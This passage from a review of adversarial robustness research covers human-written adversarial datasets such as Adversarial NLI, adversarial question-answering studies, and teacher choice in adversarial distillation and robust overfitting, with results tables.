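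Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, though they don't lie exactly in a subspace. For this case, Yang and colleagues derived a bound on the angle between matching neurons that is tight in directions where the data spread widely and loose where they hardly vary. Attacks can tighten the bound where it is loose because they add training examples that vary in those directions, while collecting more images of the same kind would not help.

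### True labels and copied labels

A known teacher network also allows a different kind of attack. The usual attack looks for a nearby input $x'$ on which the student's output $f(x')$ is far from the copied label $y$. With a teacher network $f^*$, the attacker can compare the student with the true label at the altered input instead:

$$\text{copied label: }\max_{x'} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\qquad\qquad\text{true label: }\max_{x'} L\big(f(x'),\,f^*(x')\big)$$

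Both searches stay within the perturbation budget around the original input. The true-label attack follows gradients through both networks, because changing the input changes the teacher's output too.

The two attacks agree as long as the teacher's answer is constant within the budget. Parity rules are the extreme exception, since flipping one relevant bit always changes the correct label. Gourdeau works out what happens when an attacker can flip one bit of a random string. The correct rule never fails when scored against true labels, but it fails on every input when scored against copied labels. A student who always gives the same answer fails on only half the inputs when scored against copied labels, so training against those labels would favour the student who has learned nothing.

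The choice of label also explains an odd result from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues discuss. Ilyas and colleagues altered images to fool one network, then trained a second network on the altered images with the first network's wrong labels. The second network did well on ordinary test images. The labels look like nonsense to a person, but if the first network is the teacher, they are correct because they match its output on those images.

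### How closely matching neurons tracked robustness

Yang and colleagues tested their account on CIFAR-10 images that a small four-layer teacher network had labelled. The students were about 10% wider than the teacher. To measure specialisation, they recorded each neuron's responses to a set of images and matched every teacher neuron with the student neuron in the same layer whose responses correlated best with its own. They counted a neuron as specialised if the correlation was above 0.9.

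In one comparison, students trained only on unaltered images. Some learned to reproduce the teacher's output scores for all ten classes, and others learned only which class the teacher chose. The table gives the share of attacked images on which the student agreed with the teacher.

| Training epochs | Learned the teacher's scores | Learned the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.1% | 19.1% |
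| 150 | 36.7% | 22.3% |
| 300 | 62.8% | 25.8% |

The match between neurons improved in the same order, with longer training and, by a larger margin, when students learned the scores. This also supports Ma and Ying's broader point, since ten scores per image contain more information about the teacher than one label does. In this test, learning the scores more than doubled robust accuracy without any attacks in training.

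Adversarial training with true-label attacks produced an even closer match. After 50 epochs, these students had a robust accuracy of 78.8% under PGD, compared with 74.4% for a student that had learned the scores of unaltered images for 300 epochs. After 300 epochs, they reached 88.2%. The table gives 62.8% for the same kind of training as the 74.4% student, so the test conditions evidently differed, and figures from different comparisons can't be compared directly.

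The high figures may also overstate robustness. When Yang and colleagues used a separately trained substitute network to generate the attacks, the adversarially trained student's accuracy fell to 47.0%, only 3.5 points higher than the student trained on unaltered images. This is the warning sign Carlini and colleagues describe. Either PGD missed many inputs that fool the student, or the substitute attack had looser limits.

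Another result fits poorly with the idea that the main weakness lies outside the data's subspace. Yang and colleagues ran PGD twice on each image from different starting points, then trained one student on whichever result lay closer to the subspace and another on whichever lay farther away. The student trained on the closer attacks was more robust even against the farther ones, at 89.2% compared with 83.5%. The two attacks may not have differed much, since both came from PGD, but the experiment provides no evidence that attacks farther from the subspace are more useful for training.

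Across these comparisons, a closer match usually went with higher robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues also trained three versions of a method that lowers the student's confidence on attacked images. Their robust accuracies were 47.3%, 49.3% and 52.0%, and the neurons matched more closely in the more robust versions. That doesn't prove that matching neurons cause robustness, since longer training and richer targets could improve both separately. In one exception, a student fine-tuned on images built from a robust network's internal features matched the teacher about as well as one trained for 300 epochs on the teacher's scores, but its robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 61.7%.

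## Text data written by people to fool successive models

Yang and colleagues could find the correct label of any altered image by running their teacher network. The correct label of a new English sentence is the one a human reader would give it, so people have to check the labels. In the studies below, people also write the attacks.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected data in three rounds for the entailment task, in which a model judges whether a passage entails a sentence, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). A paid writer received a passage and a target label, and had to write a sentence that fit the label but that the current model would label differently. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and kept trying until the model erred or the attempts ran out. Two other people then checked the label, and a third broke ties. The researchers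 then added the example to the training data for the model that writers attacked in the next round.

One passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. A writer who needed a contradiction wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model predicted "entailment". Two checkers chose "contradiction" and one chose "neutral", so the example kept its "contradiction" label.

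The checkers act as a passive oracle teacher for every input that appears to fool the model. They turned out to be necessary, since in round 1 the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of sentences, but the checkers confirmed a model error on only 18.3%. In the two later rounds, they confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. Nie and colleagues also trained on the sentences that the model got right, which no one checked.

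### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

The starting models were trained on SNLI and MNLI, two large entailment datasets that people wrote without trying to fool a model. In rounds 2 and 3, writers tried to fool RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. Each attempt was tested on one of several RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seeds, which made it harder for writers to exploit the quirks of a single model.

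| Round | Model attacked | Passages | Training examples | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa, trained on round 1 too | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, trained on rounds 1 and 2 too | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, instructions | 100,459 | 8.6% |

The large drop after round 1 coincides with the switch to a stronger network, so it is weak evidence of the adversarial data's effect. Rounds 2 and 3 used the same kind of network, so comparing them gives a fairer measure of the effect of another round of data. The gain was modest, with the error rate on Wikipedia passages falling from 8.1% to 6.9%.

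Nie and colleagues also set aside a test set from each round, containing only confirmed errors. The next table gives accuracy on these sets, where guessing would score 33%.

| Model and training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data only | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| BERT, plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
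| BERT, plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data only | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| RoBERTa, plus round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa, plus all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Training on a round's data raised accuracy on that round's test by at least 12 points but did little for accuracy on the next round's test. RoBERTa's 20.4% on round 3 is partly an artefact, because that test consists of examples the same group of models got wrong. The round 3 writers were not trying to fool BERT, but it still only matched guessing after training on two rounds of adversarial data. Each new model trained on all the earlier data and showed no sign of forgetting, as scores on earlier rounds rose or stayed level.

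Nie and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa on the same data with the passages removed, leaving only the writers' sentences. It scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within about three points of the model that could read the passages. A model trained on SNLI and MNLI without the passages scored no better than guessing, so the adversarial data must contain wording patterns that give away some of the labels. Much of the gain on rounds 2 and 3 could have come from those patterns. Nie and colleagues instead take the small gap to mean that the tests are extremely hard.

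### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens when collection goes on for much longer. To make this affordable, the study used only ten paragraphs from old books and reduced the task to two labels, entailed or not. It compared three separate groups of writers. The first worked without a model, the second tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that was trained after each round on everything that group had written so far.

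Each group wrote 550 sentences a round for 20 rounds. At least three other people labelled each sentence, and Wallace and colleagues kept it only if all three agreed or, after a split, four out of five did. This left about 7,000 sentences per group. Over the rounds, writers fooled the updated model less often but fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate.

Wallace and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the starting RoBERTa on each group's data. They tested each copy on almost 1,000 sentences about the same ten paragraphs, which researchers had written without trying to fool a model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but its benefit soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated RoBERTa was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data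 model was right about 79% of the time. The model trained on attacks against the fixed RoBERTa scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. Human accuracy was 93.2%.

This may be because writers facing the updated model wrote longer and more varied sentences, and the sentences' grammar became more complex from round to round, which didn't happen in the other groups. In round 20, a writer without a model contributed "michael faraday's mother was named margaret", while a writer facing the updated model fooled it with "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." The labels were also harder to guess from this group's sentences alone, with a classifier getting 69.7% of them right, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary data.

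This success has two limits. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. And although the 20 rounds improved performance on the ten paragraphs used, on two entailment sets about other texts none of the three final models did noticeably better than the RoBERTa model they had all started from.

### A randomised study that found losses

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested the method on a different task, answering questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. They randomly assigned 741 people to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another network, ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and earned the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled the model. Because assignment was random,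 differences between the groups' questions must come from the model's presence and the bonus that went with it.

Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of equal size from the passages on which someone had fooled BERT. The first contained the questions that had fooled BERT, the second a random sample of all the questions the same writers had written, whether or not they fooled BERT, and the third ordinary questions. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference.

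| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the same group | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier set written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Earlier set written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP (also written against a model) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical articles) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
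| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA (quiz questions) | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on other adversarial sets but reduced it on almost all others. Kaushik and colleagues tested models on 12 outside datasets. RoBERTa did worse on every set except DROP when trained on questions written to fool BERT than when trained on ordinary ones. BERT did significantly worse when trained on adversarial questions on 9 of the 12 sets, and by more than 10 points on 6 of those.

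As the middle column shows, models trained on the random sample did clearly better outside the adversarial sets than models trained on the successful attacks, so selecting for success made the training data worse. One reason is that this selection distorts what the questions are about. BERT was apparently good at dates, and the writers noticed. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT.

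Wrong reference answers may be another reason. If a question's reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is counted as fooled, so these mistakes build up in a set of questions chosen for fooling the model. Kaushik and colleagues had other people check only about a fifth of the questions and dropped writers with too many bad questions, so some of these mistakes probably remained.

### Questions that fit one model

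Attacks found against one model can also depend on accidents of that model's training. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) measured this on question answering. People wrote questions to fool three increasingly strong models: BiDAF (an older design), BERT and RoBERTa. Each set contains only questions that the attacked model did not answer exactly right. When the researchers retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, the new copy correctly answered 19% of the questions written to fool the original. For RoBERTa the figure was 16%. So around a sixth of these questions had worked because of accidents in one training run rather than a general weakness of the network.

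The rest transferred surprisingly well. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source and tested it on questions that had fooled RoBERTa. The score, from 0 to 100, measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference.

| Training questions | Score on questions that fooled RoBERTa | Score on ordinary SQuAD questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 22.1 | 82.8 |
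| Written to fool BiDAF | 39.9 | 80.0 |
| Written to fool BERT | 38.8 | 75.1 |
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 41.0 | 72.1 |

Training on questions written to fool a much weaker predecessor helped with RoBERTa's weaknesses almost as much as training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself, and it reduced performance on ordinary questions far less. Examples from earlier models were therefore more useful here than in the image experiments. A question that requires comparing two facts can stay difficult for the next network, whereas stored image perturbations became less effective as the weights changed.

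### What could reconcile the studies

Wallace and colleagues thought the number of rounds explained the difference. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, and in the 20-round study ordinary data led at first too. But the group that attacked a fixed RoBERTa also ended up ahead of the group without a model, so repeated updates can't be the whole explanation.

The narrowness of the source texts probably matters more. After 20 rounds, Wallace and colleagues had about 700 examples for each paragraph and tested on the same paragraphs. Kaushik and colleagues had between three and four questions per passage and tested on other texts. Attacks on rare weaknesses can cover a small area thoroughly, but when spread over thousands of passages they leave large gaps that ordinary questions would have filled. When Wallace and colleagues tested on other texts, their advantage disappeared too.

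Ordinary training data is a likely reason why Wallace and colleagues saw no losses on outside sets while Kaushik and colleagues did, and the studies' results agree closely on this point. All the models in the 20-round study had first learned from ordinary entailment data. When Bartolo and colleagues added the full SQuAD training set to the RoBERTa-fooling questions, the loss on ordinary questions disappeared. Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI after training on ordinary and adversarial data together, but 83.5% after training on adversarial data alone. Kaushik and colleagues also found smaller losses when they added their questions to 23,100 ordinary ones, though SearchQA scores stayed several points lower.

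Part of the difference also arises because the data is tied to the model it was written to fool. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a different network, on the data their writers had produced to fool RoBERTa, it made 16% fewer errors than with ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. None of these studies varied the number of rounds, the range of texts and the share of ordinary data separately, so how much each matters is still a matter of judgement. Still, someone who wants a model that works on unfamiliar text has good reason to mix in plenty of ordinary examples and to keep the failed attacks as well as the successful ones.

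### Scores and practice in 2026

Adversarial NLI has remained difficult for longer than most tests of its age. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on it without training them for the task. Averaged over the three rounds, GPT-4o scored 71.4%, the open model Qwen3.8-27B 75.2%, and Grok 4.7 77.9%, compared with 56.1% for Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa. Grok was the only one that reasoned before answering, and it was tested on only 400 items per task. The study left out the strongest models of 2026, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do.

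The same experiments suggest that writing examples to fool a model removes shortcuts. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun, the systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. Leaked test items probably don't explain the scores of the one model family whose training data they could search. Most of the Wikipedia passages from rounds 1 and 2 appeared in that data, but the writers' longer sentences almost never did.

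Researchers still use these data. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) presents a defence for language models built around public entailment classifiers, some of which were trained on Adversarial NLI. Collecting more such data from paid writers has become harder, because a writer can now use a language model to write the text. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about collecting free text from crowd workers, and 44% had noticed language-model use in their data.

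Some researchers now openly give the writing to a model. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), a language model receives a passage and a target label and writes the misleading sentence, which was the human writer's job in Adversarial NLI. People still write attacks, but their attacks may serve only as a starting point. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) starts with a set of malicious prompts, some from public hacking contests, and uses a program to generate variations on them.

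Checking labels is harder to hand over to language models than writing examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two language models write most of the sentences for a set of 368 new entailment items, but asked 14 volunteers to label the results without seeing the intended answers. They kept only the items on which every label matched the intended answer.

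## Robust networks as teachers, including earlier checkpoints of the student

Unlike a new sentence, a slightly altered image can keep its original label. A trained network can still add information that the label lacks, as Yang and colleagues found when their students learned from a network's ten output scores. That network served as the oracle, so its outputs were correct by definition, but an ordinary robust network can be wrong.

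A hard label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes, and in distillation the teacher network produces it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes distillation as training a compact student on both kinds of label, so that it can inherit the teacher's robustness as well as its accuracy. This suits developers who need a small network, since adversarial training works best in large ones.

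Adversarial distillation attacks the student at every training step and trains it to give the altered image the soft label of a robust teacher. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, write the loss in a form close to this:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta),\,T(x+\delta)\big)$$

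Here $S$ and $T$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give each class, and $\delta$ is the attack on the student. The cross-entropy CE is the usual classification loss, which falls as the student puts more probability on the correct class $y$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL is zero when the two networks give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts. Some methods give the teacher the unaltered image instead.

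The two kinds of label affect the student's training differently. With cross-entropy, a training step changes the student's score for each class in proportion to the target probability minus the probability the student assigns. As an example with illustrative numbers, suppose the image is an altered photograph of a cat and there are only three classes.

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability now | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
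| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Push from the hard label | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Push from the soft label | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, training on that soft label raises the student's probability for "cat" only as far as 0.6. A hard label would keep raising it toward 1, whether or not the image contains evidence to justify that confidence.

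Micah Goldblum and colleagues introduced adversarial distillation in 2020. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) reports that in 2021 Bojia Zi and colleagues used the teacher's soft labels to generate the attacks as well. Zi and colleagues also noticed that stronger teachers helped students only up to a point, after which the students became less robust. They attributed this to the difference in size between the two networks.

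### Robust overfitting

During long adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020. When Wei and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, measured the drop in robust accuracy on the same kind of network. They compared the best and last checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved during training. Between the two, robust accuracy fell from 52.5% to 46.2% under a 20-step PGD attack, and from 47.5% to 42.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. But accuracy on unaltered images rose from 81.6% to 84.7%, so a developer who watched only that number would have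 seen the network improve. On a larger network, robust accuracy under PGD fell by more, from 56.6% to 48.5%.

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) found that 10.2% of test images went from safe to fooled between peak robustness and the end of standard adversarial training, while 3.3% went the other way. In Angioni and colleagues' terms, the first figure is a rate of robustness negative flips, here between two checkpoints of one training run. The final network still correctly classified more than 95% of the newly fooled images when they were unaltered, but it had lost the margin that protected them, and its accuracy on them fell to almost zero as the attack budget rose to 8 brightness steps.

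### The peak checkpoint and the last checkpoint as teachers

A developer can use an earlier checkpoint to teach a new network. This form of distillation is the closest to the adversarial training loop, except that the earlier model supplies soft labels and the attacks are all new.

Lee and Chung trained an 18-layer network with PGD attacks for 200 epochs and saved two checkpoints, one from the peak (usually between epochs 100 and 120) and one from the end. They then used each checkpoint as the teacher for new students of the same architecture, trained by adversarial distillation. Students taught by the peak checkpoint overfitted less than those taught by the last one. Both teachers came from the same run and were the same size as the students, so a gap in size cannot explain the difference. A later version of a model can therefore be a worse teacher than an earlier one, even though it fits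 the training data better.

Wang and colleagues used a blend of past checkpoints instead. Alongside the network in training, with weights $\theta$, they kept a moving average of its past weights:

$$\varphi \leftarrow \gamma\varphi + (1-\gamma)\theta$$

The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more the average depends on earlier versions of the network. The network was trained on hard labels as usual, with an added penalty when its outputs on attacked images differed from those of the averaged network. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best and last checkpoints.

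| Training | PGD, best | PGD, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.5% | 46.2% | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| Averaged weights, not used as teacher | 55.1% | 47.6% | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| Averaged weights as teacher, with a gentler cut in the learning rate | 56.4% | 56.1% | 51.1% | 51.2% |

Averaging alone raised the peak but did not prevent the fall, because the average eventually consisted mostly of weights from the overfitted network. When the averaged network also acted as teacher, it kept the current network from deteriorating, which in turn kept the average good. The last row also includes the gentler cut in the learning rate, so the improvement is not due to the teacher alone, although Wang and colleagues found that adding only the teacher also reduced overfitting.

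### Stronger teachers, weaker students

Developers who don't have a good checkpoint of their own can download a robust network and use it as the teacher. Lee and Chung (2025) tested whether the most robust network available is the best choice, using Zi and colleagues' method and an 18-layer student on CIFAR-10. The table names each teacher after the first author of the work it came from. The first number in each architecture is the network's depth and the second is its width. Accuracies are measured under AutoAttack.

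| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's fall from its peak, under PGD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson (94-16) | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.44 |
| Rebuffi (70-16) | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.20 |
| Gowal (28-10) | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.01 |
| Chen (34-10) | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.15 |

The least robust of the four teachers produced the most robust student. Teacher size does not explain this, since the smallest teacher, Gowal, produced the worst student, while the much larger Rebuffi teacher produced a good one.

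Attacks made on the student lowered the Chen teacher's confidence on 98% of the training images and the Rebuffi teacher's on 68%, but the Bartoldson teacher's on only 20% and the Gowal teacher's on 15%. When a teacher's confidence stays high on an attacked image, its soft label is almost a hard label, so it gives the student little of the extra information that distillation is meant to provide.

To test whether a teacher's confidence itself harms the student, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the Rebuffi teacher's output, which made the targets more accurate and more confident. As the true label's share grew, the student's predictions under attack depended more on which training images it had seen, and the student overfit more. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of four teachers because it used a single teacher and changed only its targets.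 As a remedy, Lee and Chung gave less weight to training images on which attacks on the student did not lower the teacher's confidence. This raised students' robust accuracy on three image datasets.

### Images that 60 networks all got wrong

The 2025 paper left open why confident soft labels do harm. In 2026, Lee and Chung proposed that the harm comes from a particular set of training images. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random seeds. The methods were standard adversarial training, TRADES, and four that used distillation from the teachers in the table above. They then attacked every training image with ten steps of PGD, using each network's peak checkpoint. They call an image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks got it wrong under attack, and learnable if all 60 got it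 right.

| Architecture of the 60 networks | All 60 wrong | All 60 right |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 (designed to be small) | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The MobileNet-V2 networks missed 18% of the training set in common, and the WRN-34-10 networks missed about 3%. The paper reports the same two counts for WRN-34-10 in its CIFAR-100 results, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. The trend holds without them because the count for WRN-28-10 is nearly as low.

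Lee and Chung conclude that most of these images are not simply corrupted, because larger networks can learn them. They also reconstructed what the 18-layer network had extracted from an image by searching for a picture that produced the same activity in its second-to-last layer. The search recovered a clear object for learnable images and noise or distorted shapes for unlearnable ones.

However, the counts may overstate how well larger networks generalise, because they are based on training images, which a larger network can also classify correctly by memorising them. Using each network at its peak only reduces this problem, since robust accuracy on training images is already rising by then.

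### How a confident teacher could force memorisation

Lee and Chung proved in a simplified model that unlearnable images cause robust overfitting. Each image belongs to one of two classes and consists of several patches. One patch holds the signal that determines the label, and the others hold random noise. In most images the signal is a pattern $u$ that the student can detect. In a few it is a different pattern $v$, and the student's weights are fixed so that they never respond to it. The good and bad teachers are both robust, and both are confident on images containing $u$. The bad teacher also detects $v$, but the good teacher does not, so it gives each class a probability of one half on images containing $v$.

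Let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give the correct class. In this model, training pushes the student's score for the correct class by an amount proportional to $p_T-p_S$. The dynamics then run as follows:

1. The student learns $u$ early. Its probabilities on the learnable images approach 1, and the push from those images fades.
2. On an image with $v$, the student sees no signal, so $p_S$ is about 0.5. The bad teacher says almost 1, which leaves a steady push of about 0.5.
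3. The student can only respond to that push by fitting the noise patches of that particular image.
4. An attacker can later add the memorised noise pattern to a new image and outweigh $u$.

With the good teacher, $p_T$ is also 0.5 on the images with $v$, so there is almost no push at step 2 and nothing to memorise. By the theorem, the student's robust error on new images with $u$ then approaches zero, over a training time longer than memorisation would have taken. With the bad teacher, the error is at least close to one half, even though the student has learned $u$. Hard labels have the same effect as the bad teacher. Without any images of the second kind, standard adversarial training succeeds.

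The proof needs strong assumptions. The student has only two layers, and its inability to detect $v$ is assumed. The number of features must grow at least roughly as fast as the square of the number of images. Attacks during training can alter only the signal patch, while attacks at test time can alter the whole image. Lee and Chung argue that a failure in such an easy setting must come from the teacher's labels. But restricting training attacks to the signal patch also means that they never exploit the memorised noise, which may make memorisation more harmful than in real training.

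The model also fits the experiment with checkpoints imperfectly. In the model, the bad teacher is confident because it detects a real pattern, and neither teacher relies on noise. A last checkpoint with the student's architecture should be as unable to detect $v$ as the student is, so its confidence on those images presumably comes from memorised noise. The explanation is still plausible there because the push on the student would be the same in either case.

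### What happened on real images

To test the theory on CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. As their share grew, 18-layer networks overfitted more under standard adversarial training and under the Gowal teacher. Under the Chen teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%. Those students never reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, as we would expect if they didn't learn the unlearnable images.

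Lee and Chung also shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and left all other labels correct. A network given standard adversarial training still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled images, so it must have memorised them. Its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, robust test accuracy dropped severely. Correct labels on the unlearnable images therefore helped this student no more than random ones. This is the most convincing evidence for the theory, because shuffling those labels would have changed robust test accuracy if the network had been learning anything general from the images.

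Varying the perturbation budget provides a further check, because fewer images are unlearnable when attacks are weaker. The table gives the number of unlearnable images for the 18-layer network and the robust accuracy of students trained with two of the teachers.

| Budget (brightness steps) | Unlearnable images | Student of the Chen teacher | Student of the Gowal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 80.2% | 79.5% |
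| 4 | 642 | 72.0% | 65.5% |
| 6 | 2,518 | 63.4% | 52.3% |
| 8 | 5,217 | 55.5% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 7,865 | 48.1% | 35.3% |

The choice of teacher hardly mattered with only 38 unlearnable images, but it made a difference of almost 14 points at 8 steps. A larger budget also makes everything else harder, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the shuffled labels.

### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

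The theory suggests choosing a teacher that is unsure about the images the student cannot learn. Lee and Chung measure this uncertainty with entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the teacher gives class $c$. Entropy is 0 for a teacher that is certain and 2.30 for one that gives ten classes equal probability. A developer can find the images with one network instead of 60, by training a network of the student's kind, taking its peak checkpoint, and collecting the training images it gets wrong under attack. The developer can then average each candidate teacher's entropy on attacked versions of those images.

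Across 19 public robust networks used as teachers, this average correlated strongly with the students' robust accuracy (coefficient above 0.9). The teachers' own robust accuracy was not a useful predictor. Lee and Chung then used five distillation methods to compare a teacher with an entropy of 0.059 and one with an entropy of 1.882. A teacher has an entropy of 0.059 if it gives one class a probability of about 99.3% and divides the rest evenly among the others. An entropy of 1.882 corresponds to roughly an even guess among six or seven classes.

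| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Robust accuracy, PGD | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Fall in robust accuracy from the peak (points) | 7.2 | 0.5 |

Under AutoAttack, the worst method with the uncertain teacher reached 48.7% accuracy, while the best method with the confident teacher reached 43.9%. The choice of teacher therefore mattered more than the differences between the methods.

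Overfitting seems to explain only part of the gap. If the fall from the peak was measured with the same PGD attack, the confident teacher's students peaked at about 50% and the uncertain teacher's at about 55.5%, so stopping at the peak would have closed about half of the 12.5-point gap. The two teachers also differed in more than their entropy, and those other differences could explain the rest. The rule is still easy to apply, and a developer can combine it with early stopping.

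### Robust overfitting as a game that the trainer wins

Wang and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to cuts in the learning rate during training. Like Balcan and colleagues, they treat adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a learner. They argue that the smaller steps after a cut let the learner draw complicated boundaries around individual images, so it becomes too good at fitting attacks. In their experiments, robust test accuracy started to fall when they made the cut, whether early or late, and stayed level to the end of training when they made none.

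They also took altered training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested the network on them again from epoch 150 onwards. Without a cut in the learning rate, the later network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. After a cut, it classified most of them correctly while its robust accuracy on test images was falling, so a network can learn to resist earlier attacks even as it becomes less robust to new ones.

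They attribute the damage to the network memorising false associations. If an attack adds dog-like patterns to a training photograph of a cat, and the network memorises the image as a cat, it learns to link those patterns with "cat". A test photograph of a dog already contains such patterns, so an attacker needs less effort to make the network classify it as a cat. If this is right, training errors from cat to dog before the cut should predict new test errors from dog to cat after it. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation grew steadily after the cut and was almost absent without one.

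This account and Lee and Chung's both attribute overfitting to memorisation. They can both be true, because this one explains when the network becomes able to memorise and Lee and Chung's explains which images it has to memorise. An uncertain teacher helps on either account because it doesn't train the student to be certain about images that the student could only memorise. But the accounts disagree about the learning rate. In Lee and Chung's model the rate is constant and memorisation only needs enough time, whereas Wang and colleagues saw no overfitting without a cut in the rate. Lee and Chung's own experiments cut the rate at epochs 100 and 150, so they don't settle whether a cut is necessary. Training with a confident teacher and no cut would help settle this.

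The accounts also make different predictions for large budgets. More images become unlearnable as the budget grows, which should make overfitting worse. Wang and colleagues found that overfitting worsened up to about 10 brightness steps and then became milder, which they attribute to an attacker too strong for the trainer to memorise. Following the same reasoning, they raised the training budget after the cut, which reduced overfitting but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images somewhat.

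Wei and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to rule out the eight other classes in CIFAR-10, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the image is a car, and a hard label penalises that. Late in training, the network lowers its loss by giving up shared features, and it becomes less robust. A soft label that assigns some probability to "truck" lets the network keep them. Wei and colleagues found that reliance on shared features was highest near the peak in robustness and much lower at the end of training, but hardly fell with distillation. These findings are correlational, and the explanation does little to explain why some robust teachers fail, unless their soft labels are too confident to protect shared features.

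### A teacher that trains on the student's attacks

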